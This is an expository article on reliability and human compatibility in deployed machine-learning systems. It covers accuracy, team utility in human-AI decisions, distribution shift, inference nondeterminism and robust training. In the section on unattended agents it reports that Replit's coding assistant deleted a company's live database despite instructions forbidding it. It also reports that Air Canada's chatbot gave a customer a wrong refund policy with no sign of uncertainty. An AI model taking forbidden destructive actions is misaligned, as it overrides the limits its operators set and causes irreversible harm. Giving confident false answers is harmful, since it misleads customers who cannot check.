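# Reliability and human compatibility as design goals for deployed machine-learning systems

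## What reliability and human compatibility mean

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will soon return gives a learning program the records and outcomes of past patients. The program produces a model, a mathematical rule that turns a new patient's record into a prediction. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right in a test set kept separate from the training examples. Two further design goals are reliability, which concerns how steadily a system behaves and what happens when it fails, and human compatibility, which concerns how well its behaviour fits the people who use it.

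### What accuracy measures and what it hides

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how a test score is calculated. The evaluator compares the model's output on each case with the right answer, records an error for that case and averages the errors. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, accuracy is one minus that average, so a model that labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly has an accuracy of 95%. The score is also a good estimate of the model's average result on future cases if there are enough test cases, they played no part in building the model, and they are independent draws from the same source as the future cases.

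*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh et al., 2022) points out that averaging ignores the details of each case once the answer has been marked. A vision system that misses a pedestrian on the pavement gets the same mark as one that misses a pedestrian crossing the road. An accuracy figure therefore does not show which cases fail or how much harm the failures cause. It also does not show whether anyone could have foreseen the failures, which matters a great deal to a person who has to decide when to follow the system.

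Suppose a doctor uses a model that predicts whether patients will be readmitted to hospital. One version is wrong about all young patients with low blood pressure, who make up a tenth of patients, and right about everyone else. Another version is also wrong about a tenth of patients, but its errors follow no pattern. Both are 90% accurate. If the doctor knows the first version's weakness, she can judge the young patients with low blood pressure herself and follow the model for everyone else. With the second version, each prediction has the same one-in-ten chance of being wrong, so she must either check them all or accept errors she cannot locate.

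Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people can learn such patterns. Online workers played a game in which they sorted objects with advice from an AI. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and getting the answer without the AI earned nothing. The researchers generated the sorting rule at random, so players could score well only by learning when the AI erred. When the AI erred only on objects of one description, such as small circles, the share of players who chose the best action climbed to 100% over the game. Players learned more slowly when the AI was right about some of the objects that fitted the description. When it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the description and 15% of the rest, the share stayed near 50%.

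The result supports the doctor's case, with some reservations. The game was artificial, each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. The payoffs may also explain part of the difference. With errors on both sides, accepting Marvin's advice on an object outside the description earned only about one cent on average, so even players who understood the pattern had little reason to trust the advice.

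### The four parts of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts: how consistently a system behaves, how well it holds up under changed conditions, how well it signals its likely failures, and how well it limits the harm from them. The paper gives numerical measures for each part. It is about agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps by using tools, but the same parts make sense for simpler systems. The examples below are adapted from the paper.

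Consistency means that the same request under the same conditions produces the same result. An airline's service agent is inconsistent if it approves a refund on three attempts and refuses it on two, given the same request and policy. Robustness means that performance does not drop because of changes that should not matter. A travel-booking agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM" is not robust.

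Predictability means that users can tell where the system is likely to fail, chiefly from the confidence it reports. For example, if a code-review program is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a team that lets it block changes automatically at high confidence will block many sound changes. Bounded harm, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety in a deliberately narrow sense, concerns how bad the failures are. Two file-management programs may each complete 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents.

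Accuracy is still necessary, since a service agent that wrongly refused every refund would be perfectly consistent. The other measures are needed too, because two imperfect systems with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues, who make this argument, grant that a perfect system would not need the other measures, since a system that is never wrong is also never inconsistent. They found that reliability improved far less than accuracy across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, which supports their argument. They also concede that more of each part of reliability is not always better. For example, a brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is consistent but of little use.

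### Worst cases and averages

The four parts come from safety-critical engineering, the design of aircraft, reactors, railways and other systems whose failure can kill people. Flight-critical software must behave deterministically. Aviation equipment must work under extreme temperatures and vibration. Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures, and aircraft certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

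Engineers in these fields also have an older and stricter definition of reliability: the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not apply it to agents. Nobody has yet settled what counts as an agent's failure (a right result reached by an unsafe route, for example). The range of requests is also open-ended, and the surrounding software keeps changing. Their four parts are a working substitute that evaluators can measure now.

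Safety engineers design for the worst case. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US scientific advisory body, defines risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. Engineers try to identify every harm a system could cause, estimate the frequency and severity of each, and change the design until the risk falls below a level that society tolerates. Average performance can hide these harms, because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time scores well on average even if it causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

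Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee that wrote the National Academies' report, says in their *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* that machine-learning researchers have generally attended to average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent, but the standards for critical subsystems require failure rates below one in a billion. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts errors per image and the other normally counts failures per hour of operation. Still, the National Academies judge the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The rest of the system therefore has to allow for the model's errors, as when a self-driving car slows down and leaves more room around an object it cannot identify.

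Machine learning came to judge systems by their average performance for practical reasons. Early AI researchers promised far more than they delivered; in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. After funding cuts, DARPA, the US defence research agency, needed a way to tell whether the field was advancing. In the late 1980s, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, it adopted the Common Task Framework, under which researchers worked on a concrete problem with public data and evaluators scored the results on unseen cases. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the idea to Frederick Jelinek's work from the mid-1980s and describes its early spread to speech recognition and machine translation. Public leaderboards became part of the method, and beating the best existing score became the main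 justification for a new algorithm.

An average suits this kind of contest. It gives one number for ranking, and a test set of moderate size estimates it well, whereas a one-in-a-billion failure would almost never appear among 10,000 test cases. An average also suits comparisons between learning algorithms, which Hutchinson and colleagues argue are what research practice serves, rather than predictions of how a model will work in a particular place. They examined 200 papers from leading conferences in language processing and computer vision between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 76 reported accuracy or error rate, the most common kind of measure, and 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data. Only 26 gave error bars.

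### Human compatibility

A bound on a system's worst-case performance does not ensure that people can use the system well. *Reliable and Robust Machine Learning*, a 2020 project page from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), therefore lists both worst-case performance and tools that people without expertise can easily understand and work with. The second demand is the core of human compatibility, which is how well a system's behaviour fits the expectations, skills and habits of the people who use it or act alongside it.

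Users' expectations take the form of a mental model of when the system can be trusted. Bansal and colleagues describe this model as the user's guess at the system's error boundary, which separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong. When the guess is wrong, the user follows bad advice or rejects good advice. Some mismatch is hard to avoid because person and machine often work from different information. A doctor may know that a patient skips medication, while the system may draw on recent test results. The shape of the boundary also matters, since players in the Marvin game scored lower when the errors followed two separate descriptions than when they followed one.

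A good mental model of a system can help people work around its faults, as well as judge when to override it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a user study in which participants commanded units in a combat game with help from AIs in which the researchers had planted faults. One AI stopped attacking if an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map while the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this fault could keep the AI working by using their own units to draw the enemy out of that corner.

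The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "human compatible" more broadly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. His proposal concerns what objective a machine should have, while human compatibility as defined here concerns whether people can work well with a system whose task is already fixed.

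### Three settings

The requirements for reliability and human compatibility depend on who acts on the system's output. When a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) advises a professional, the professional makes the final decision. For example, the readmission model recommends whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient programme, and the doctor accepts or overrides the recommendation. Reliability here requires above all that the model make its errors in cases where the doctor can learn to expect them. Compatibility requires that she can recognise those cases from what she knows about the patient, and that checking the advice takes less effort than deciding unaided.

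Members of the public often cannot check what a language model tells them. One Air Canada customer asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereavement travel. The chatbot told him he could claim a refund within 90 days of ticket issue, even after the trip. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its policy ruled out claims after travel. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues note that the chatbot gave no sign of uncertainty and had no way to defer to an authoritative source.

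Practice with the system can't help a customer who asks only one question. One player whom Bansal and colleagues followed closely made most of her wrong decisions before round 45 of the Marvin game. Any warning has to come with the answer, in words a layperson will understand, and the answer should not depend on how the customer phrases the question.

When an agent acts alone, its work may take effect before anyone can review it. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database although its instructions forbade this. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it works unattended. The first priority is therefore to bound the harm an agent can do by limiting what it may delete, buy or disclose. Compatibility means following its instructions as their author meant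 them and leaving the work in a state that a person can inspect and take over.

### When the goals pull apart

A strong, dependable system can still be a poor partner. Chess engines play near-perfect moves, but people who copy those moves often cannot follow them up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied this problem by pairing strong engines with Maia, a program that imitates weak human players, in this case those around the 20th percentile on an online chess site. In one format, a coin toss before each move decided which partner would play it. In another, the stronger partner named a type of piece and Maia chose the move.

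The researchers built three engines that took the weaker partner into account. When each side had Maia as its partner, all three beat Leela, a much stronger conventional engine, in both formats. One of them scored about 60% in the piece-naming format, although it scored only 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess. Weakness alone does not explain the result, since Maia did badly in the senior role. The matches show that an engine can work better with a weaker partner without being stronger at chess, but no human played in them, so they do not show how much human players would gain.

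The opposite failure is a system that is easy to use but often wrong. In Air Canada's case, the chatbot gave a direct answer that the customer could act on at once, and nothing in it prompted him to look further. Making a system more pleasant without making it more reliable can lead people to act on more of its errors.

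## Choosing a model by the result its users get

When a person makes the final decision, team performance is a better basis for choosing a model than accuracy, which developers usually use. Team performance is the quality of the decisions that the person and system reach together, minus a penalty for the person's effort. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) expresses this goal as a formula that developers can use to compare finished models. The researchers also tried to train models to optimize it directly.

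### Accepting advice or solving the case

The formula covers one common arrangement, in which a classifier recommends an answer and reports its confidence, the probability that the answer is right. The user either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses β (beta) points, where β is at least 1. Solving the case also deducts λ (lambda) points for time and effort, which accepting does not. A user who solves a case gets it right with probability a.

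Suppose the recommendation is right with probability p. Accepting it earns 1 with probability p and loses β otherwise, which averages (1 + β)p − β. By the same reasoning, solving the case is worth (1 + β)a − β − λ. Accepting is at least as good as solving when p reaches the threshold

c = a − λ/(1 + β).

A sensible user therefore accepts advice that is slightly less reliable than her own work, because it saves her effort. The gap she accepts shrinks as mistakes become more serious. For a user who is never wrong and whose effort to solve a case counts as a loss of 0.5, the threshold for accepting advice is 75% reliability if the penalty for a mistake is 1 and about 92% if it is 5.

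Expected team utility is the average of these values over all cases. If the user accepts a share s of the cases, and the model is right on a fraction p of those, the team earns

s × [(1 + β)p − β] + (1 − s) × [(1 + β)a − β − λ].

The model's accuracy on the remaining cases does not appear in the formula, because the user ignores its advice there.

Suppose the doctor with the readmission model is right 90% of the time on her own, a mistake scores −4, and solving a case takes off 0.2. Her threshold is 0.9 − 0.2/5 = 0.86, and each case she solves is worth 5 × 0.9 − 4 − 0.2 = 0.3. She can choose between two models.

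| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases the doctor accepts | 50% | 70% |
| Model's accuracy on those cases | 96% | 97% |
| Model's accuracy on the rest | 85% | 70% |
| Model's overall accuracy | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 93.0% | 94.9% |
| Team utility per case | 0.55 | 0.685 |

Model A is more accurate, but the doctor does better with model B. An accepted case is worth 0.8 with A and 0.85 with B, and she can accept more cases with B. Her final decisions are right more often, even though she solves fewer cases herself. B's poor record on the other 30% of cases doesn't hurt her results, as long as its confidence is low on those cases.

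### Training on team utility

Most classifiers learn by minimising log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Improving on any case lowers log-loss, even if the user would solve that case anyway. Raising the probability of the right answer from 50% to 60% lowers log-loss by 0.18, while raising it from 90% to 99% lowers it by 0.10. For the doctor, the first change adds nothing and the second adds 0.45. A simple model that cannot improve on every case may therefore improve on the wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues proposed training on expected team utility instead, so that the model trades accuracy where users ignore it for accuracy where they rely on it.

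This change makes it hard to start training. At each training step, the program calculates how a slight change in the model's parameters would affect the score (the gradient) and moves the parameters in the direction that improves it. But team utility is flat below the acceptance threshold, since the user solves the case whether the model's confidence is 55% or 65%. A new model with random parameters is unsure about nearly every case, so the gradient is zero and the parameters don't move. The researchers therefore started from a model they had already trained for accuracy. That model was confident about many cases, and those cases gave a nonzero gradient.

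The same obstacle occurs throughout decision-focused learning, the field that trains predictive models on the quality of the decisions they lead to. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) describes two common remedies: smoothing the decision problem so that its solution changes gradually, and training on a surrogate loss, a stand-in that varies smoothly but still reflects decision quality. In an experiment on choosing the most valuable item from a list, *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) found that mild smoothing left the gradient at zero, while strong smoothing gave solutions very different from those of the original problem. Bansal and colleagues also tried a surrogate, which equalled log-loss above the threshold and stayed constant below it, but any gains were marginal.

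### Results on six datasets

The researchers tested their method on two synthetic datasets and four real ones, covering German credit applications, FICO credit risk, criminal recidivism and deaths in hospital (the MIMIC dataset). They trained a linear model and a small neural network on each. In the main experiment, the user was always right, and the penalty was 1 for a mistake and 0.5 for solving a case, so each case the user solved was worth 0.5.

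They scored the models by expected utility, which used the probability the model assigned to the true answer, and by empirical utility, which added up the payoffs from actual right and wrong decisions. The table gives the change in each score from training on team utility instead of log-loss, with the linear model first and the network second.

| Dataset | Accuracy (percentage points) | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
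|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | −24.7 / −24.4 | +0.013 / +0.028 | −0.075 / −0.074 |
| German credit | −1.5 / −3.6 | 0 / −0.027 | −0.019 / −0.056 |
| Recidivism | −17.0 / −16.8 | +0.015 / +0.033 | −0.020 / −0.021 |
| MIMIC | −0.4 / −0.1 | +0.066 / +0.049 | −0.035 / −0.029 |
| Moons (synthetic) | −2.0 / 0 | +0.079 / +0.049 | −0.006 / +0.006 |
| Scenario1 (synthetic) | −16.5 / −10.0 | +0.102 / +0.080 | +0.061 / +0.057 |

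Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. Empirical utility fell in all eight comparisons on real data. (The paper disagrees with itself about the linear model on Scenario1. Its text has expected utility rising from 0.524 to 0.606, but the gain of 0.102 in its table gives 0.626.)

The FICO and recidivism results show how a gain on one measure could be a loss on the other. After training, both models on both datasets had an expected utility of 0.5, which is what users would get by solving every case themselves. On FICO, the model had learned to give low-confidence predictions for every case. This was worse for users in actual payoffs, because the accurate linear model had been earning them 0.575 per case.

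Bansal and colleagues attribute the gap to a known mismatch between the losses used in training and the measures used in evaluation. Part of the gap comes from their training formula. With these values, accepting advice from a model that reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per case, more than the 0.5 earned when the user solves the case. But the training formula credits 0.6 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one, which averages 0.36, so it favours a model that lowers its confidence and leaves such cases to the user. The doctor's example doesn't have this fault because it uses actual payoffs.

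The researchers also ruled out poor optimisation as the whole explanation. They reduced each real dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model. The models with the highest expected utility still had lower empirical utility than the log-loss models on five of the six datasets. When the researchers searched for the highest empirical utility instead, they found better models for four datasets, but the gains on real data were only 0.005 on MIMIC and 0.007 on recidivism.

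The evidence for training on team utility is weak, but using the formula to choose among finished models is easier to defend. A developer can calculate each candidate's empirical utility on test cases, which needs no gradient, and compare it with the utility users would get without any model. This comparison depends on good estimates of the users' skill and the loss from their mistakes.

### Real users

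These experiments used a simulated user instead of people. This user was assumed to be rational, to trust the model's stated confidence as correct, and to be equally skilled at every case. Later studies have tested each of these assumptions.

Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, dropped the assumption of uniform skill. Their participants sorted photographs into ten classes: five everyday objects, such as churches and parachutes, and five dog breeds. In a pilot study, people working alone got 86% of the objects right but only 46% of the dogs. The researchers assumed that people take advice mainly when they doubt their own judgement, so they gave more weight to training images that people were less confident about. They measured that confidence by how much the pilot participants agreed on each image.

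They then randomly assigned people to a standard model or the reweighted one and analysed the results of 130 attentive participants. The reweighted model was less accurate on its own (67% against 73%), but its users were 75% accurate, compared with 68% for users of the standard model. Most of the gain came from the dogs. On the objects, the reweighted model was right only 63% of the time, yet its users still got 86% right, so they evidently ignored much of its bad advice.

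This is good evidence that a less accurate model can lead real people to better decisions. However, the researchers stopped training both models early, because fully trained ones would have been so accurate that people could add little. The best team also beat the standard model on its own by only two percentage points.

Bad advice on easy cases may also damage trust. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) used the same photographs to simulate teams in which users followed advice on difficult cases less often if the model had contradicted them on cases they felt sure about. A model trained for team accuracy under this assumption was right 65.0% of the time on its own, compared with 69.9% for a standard model, but teams using it were right 70.9% of the time, compared with 69.1% for teams using the standard model. This advantage was under two percentage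 points, compared with seven in the live experiment. The simulation assumed the size of the trust effect, and a trial with real users would have to measure it.

Real users also respond to confidence in ways the formula does not allow for. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people adjusted their answers after only about half of the advice they received. Overstating the confidence of roughly accurate advice improved their final decisions. The researchers acknowledge that this can mislead users and say the method is not suitable for practical use.

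An AI's confidence may be hard to use, even when it is correct, if it fits badly with what users already believe. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could change their guess after seeing an AI's confidence. In three groups the AI's confidence was perfectly calibrated (it matched the actual odds). The researchers varied which cards players saw, so that the AI's confidence fitted the players' own well in two groups and badly in the third. Players who started with the worse guess switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the groups with a good fit. Adjusting the AI's confidence in the badly fitting group to account for the players' own gained only about two points.

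*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from a less artificial task, in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both language models released in 2024. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. Even so, the workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight a rational user would have, and GPT-4o was more accurate alone than with a worker. Kong and colleagues estimate that the right level of trust would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 more points with GPT-4o and almost none with Llama.

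Users' skill can also change. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports on people who checked factual claims with and without AI help. Between the first and third waves of experiments, the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the form of help that had worked best earlier no longer gave a significant benefit. A model chosen to suit its users' skill at launch may therefore stop being the right choice as they learn.

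### When accuracy and team performance agree

Accuracy and team performance don't conflict if a model reports the true probability of each answer, given the information it has. A rational user then accepts the model's answer exactly when doing so improves her expected result, and no other model with the same information can give her a better one. Such a model is also as accurate as that information allows. Conflict arises when a model is too simple to get close to the true probabilities in every case and has to do worse on some cases to do better on others.

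High accuracy does not guarantee high team utility. The neural network trained on log-loss for Scenario1 was right on essentially every case, yet its empirical team utility was only 0.854 out of 1. At the costs used, this means the user was solving roughly 29% of the cases because the model, though right, was not confident enough.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved a related result for decisions such as how much stock a shop should order. One approach fits a model to the data and then finds the best decision under that model. The other picks the model whose decisions would have worked best on the data. With enough data, the first approach gives better results if the family of models includes the true one; otherwise the second does. The proof assumes smooth problems, whereas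 the acceptance threshold creates a sharp jump, so the result supports the argument about advice only by analogy.

Amin and colleagues' simulation also suggests that a more flexible system can ease the conflict. They trained one model to agree with people on cases where people feel confident, and another to be right where people feel unsure. Each case went to whichever model was more confident. The combined system was the most accurate adviser in the comparison, at 82.6%, and produced the best teams, at 75.1%. Even so, the simulated users would have done better to accept all of its advice.

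Kong and colleagues showed mathematically that a more capable model can make some users less accurate if they count the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor and a model both rely on the same blood test. If she treats the model's agreement as independent confirmation, she counts the test twice. For a user who ignores the overlap but otherwise gives the model full weight, this risk begins when she already has more than half of the model's evidence. The overlap in the study's data was too small to test how much real workers make this mistake. If they do, a developer could help by training the model to supply information users lack, even if its own accuracy stays the same.

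### When nobody checks

If the hospital lets the model decide alone, model A becomes a better choice than model B. Every case is now an accepted case, so utility depends on overall accuracy. Model A's utility is 5 × 0.905 − 4 = 0.525 per case, and model B's is 0.445. The 30% of cases on which B is weak were worth 0.3 each when the doctor solved them, but are now worth −0.5 each on average. A model tuned for supervised use may therefore be unfit to run unattended.

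The doctor's involvement raises utility by 0.24 with model B but by only 0.025 with model A, so a small increase in the cost of her time would mean that A gives higher utility without her. A developer therefore needs to compare the team with the system alone as well as with the person alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) makes both comparisons for several sets of existing results. In a study of melanoma diagnosis, clinicians with AI support scored 8.4 percentage points above unaided clinicians but about 2 points (roughly two standard errors) below the AI alone. On a coding benchmark, the agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%.

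An unattended agent needs to be more reliable at each step when a task has many steps. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) notes that if a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing it correctly is p to the power n. At 95% per step, an agent would complete only about 36% of 20-step tasks. The paper treats this as an upper bound because errors can cascade, but some agents can exceed it, either because their errors cluster in a few runs and leave more of the others intact, or because they notice and correct their mistakes. Still, accuracy on single steps is a poor measure of whether an agent can be left unattended.

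*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes five tiers of autonomy, defined by what an agent does and who takes over when it cannot continue. At T0 and T1, the agent only makes suggestions or helps with single actions that a person starts. A T2 agent carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action, so an agent preparing loan applications pauses before each change to the bank's records. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard, so it must recognise the cases it cannot handle. A T4 agent, such as a system that blocks fraudulent card payments within milliseconds, acts without waiting for a person's approval. Software must stop it from exceeding its limits, and it must put itself into a tested safe state if it cannot continue.

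Average utility, like average accuracy, can hide rare disasters, so the higher tiers need a stricter standard. Hsu and colleagues would refuse to certify an agent that falls below a minimum safety standard, however good its average performance. Rabanser and colleagues likewise treat safety as a hard constraint rather than as part of their overall reliability score.

These demands also apply to part of a supervised system's work. In the accept-or-solve model, the user does not examine the advice she accepts, so any error in it takes effect as it would in an unattended system. Bansal and colleagues warn that this policy can be dangerous in practice, for instance when conditions change and a model that is no longer right stays confident. Hsu and colleagues would check the approval logs of agents meant to work under supervision. An agent fails the test for its tier if people approve its actions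 by reflex.

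## Making results hold up under changed conditions

A model that performs well on test cases will perform well in use only if the conditions are similar. Hospitals, cameras and customers' phrasing often differ from those in the data. Even the same question can get different answers at different times. Developers can make a system steadier by changing its training, combining several models or making the computation repeatable. Agents also need ways to catch and undo errors partway through a task.

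### Why equal test scores can hide different behaviour

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. This would happen to the readmission model if a second hospital adopted it, or if the first began to admit older patients. Testing the model on the original hospital's records would not show how it performs after either change.

Changed conditions are especially harmful when a model relies on a feature that is only incidentally correlated with the right answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, so it helped the classifier on photographs taken after a doctor's examination. The ink is missing when a classifier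 is used to help make the diagnosis, because no one has marked the lesion yet.

The researchers mainly study a less obvious problem, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models with equally good test scores, so that an arbitrary detail, such as the random numbers it starts from, determines which one the developer gets. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in those numbers. On ordinary photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

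The same problem appeared in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten copies varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A developer can test several copies under the conditions expected in use and keep the best. This need not lower average accuracy, because the copies perform about equally well on the standard test.

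Language models can also differ in how they react to small changes of wording. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them matched human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). Each version then rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The gap between the two ratings followed the real share of women in each profession closely in some versions (a correlation of 0.7) and loosely in others (0.3). These models are small and old, but an ordinary test score still does not show how a model reacts to rewording, so evaluators have to test that directly.

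### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same question should always produce the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which the company gave one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

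A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its chips divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the model chooses, and all later text builds on that choice.

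Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how test scores varied when models ran at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

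Most remedies slow the system without affecting accuracy. Thinking Machines kept the order of the sums the same for all batch sizes, which made all 1,000 texts identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss, with the same approach cutting the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. Their own system, CoRun, instead fills each batch up to a fixed size while the model is generating text, so that the chips always divide the sums in the same way. In one measurement, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the fixed order and 32.6 with CoRun. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that checks only the requests that need repeatable answers, so its overhead grows with their share of the traffic.

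Training is a weaker remedy. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained small models to widen the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens. The share of answers that changed with batch size fell only from 53.8% to 38.1%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

Repeatable computation makes faults easier to reproduce and gives customers who ask a question in the same words the same answer. The answer can still be wrong, and a customer who words the question differently may get a different one.

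### Training for varied conditions

Varied training data makes it harder for a model to rely on accidental features. Developers can collect examples from more places or use augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing examples, such as blurred or recoloured photographs with the same labels. They can also take a model already trained on a large, varied collection and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own task.

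Another approach changes the goal of training. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sorts the examples into groups chosen in advance and minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

minimise over θ: the largest L_g(θ) among all groups g,

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g.

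Suppose one readmission model is right about 60% of young patients with low blood pressure, who make up a tenth of patients, and 98% of everyone else, which gives it an overall accuracy of 94.2%. A second model is right about 88% of those young patients and 94% of everyone else, or 93.4% overall. The first model has the lower average error rate, by 0.8 points, but the second has a much lower error rate on the worst group. The first may still suit a doctor who knows its weakness and judges those patients herself. If nobody checks the predictions, the second protects the young patients much better.

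Large neural networks complicate group DRO because they can fit every training example almost perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves the method nothing to correct, even though the model still fails on new cases from some groups. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, addressed this with strong regularisation, either penalising large parameter values or stopping training early. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

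A later comparison, *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023), was less favourable. It evaluated more than 500 image classifiers on three real datasets. The tasks were to identify animals photographed by automatic cameras, classify land use in satellite images and find breast cancer in tissue samples. The changed conditions included new camera locations, later years and different hospitals.

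Each model's holistic reliability score was the average of five scores between 0 and 1: its accuracy on familiar data, the share of that accuracy it kept under distribution shift, the share it kept under adversarial attack (tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors), its calibration, and its ability to detect images unrelated to the task.

| Technique | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
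| Ensembles of up to five models | Accuracy, both kinds of robustness, calibration | Detection of unrelated images |
| Augmentation | Everything except accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on familiar data |
| Fine-tuning a pre-trained model | Robustness to shift, calibration, detection | Robustness to attack was low on the cancer task |
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | Robustness to attack | Accuracy and robustness to shift fell on the animal task |
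| Rescaling confidence after training | Calibration | Other properties did not change |
| Group DRO and related methods | Calibration, slightly, on the animal task | No consistent gain in robustness to shift |

Ensembles raised the holistic score by 0.12 on average, and augmentation and fine-tuning by about 0.08 each. These figures compare the best model of each type with the best ordinary one, so techniques that were tried more times had an advantage. The holistic score can also hide a serious weakness in one property, just as average accuracy can hide poor performance on one group. The five scores were mostly unrelated, so a developer cannot infer one from another.

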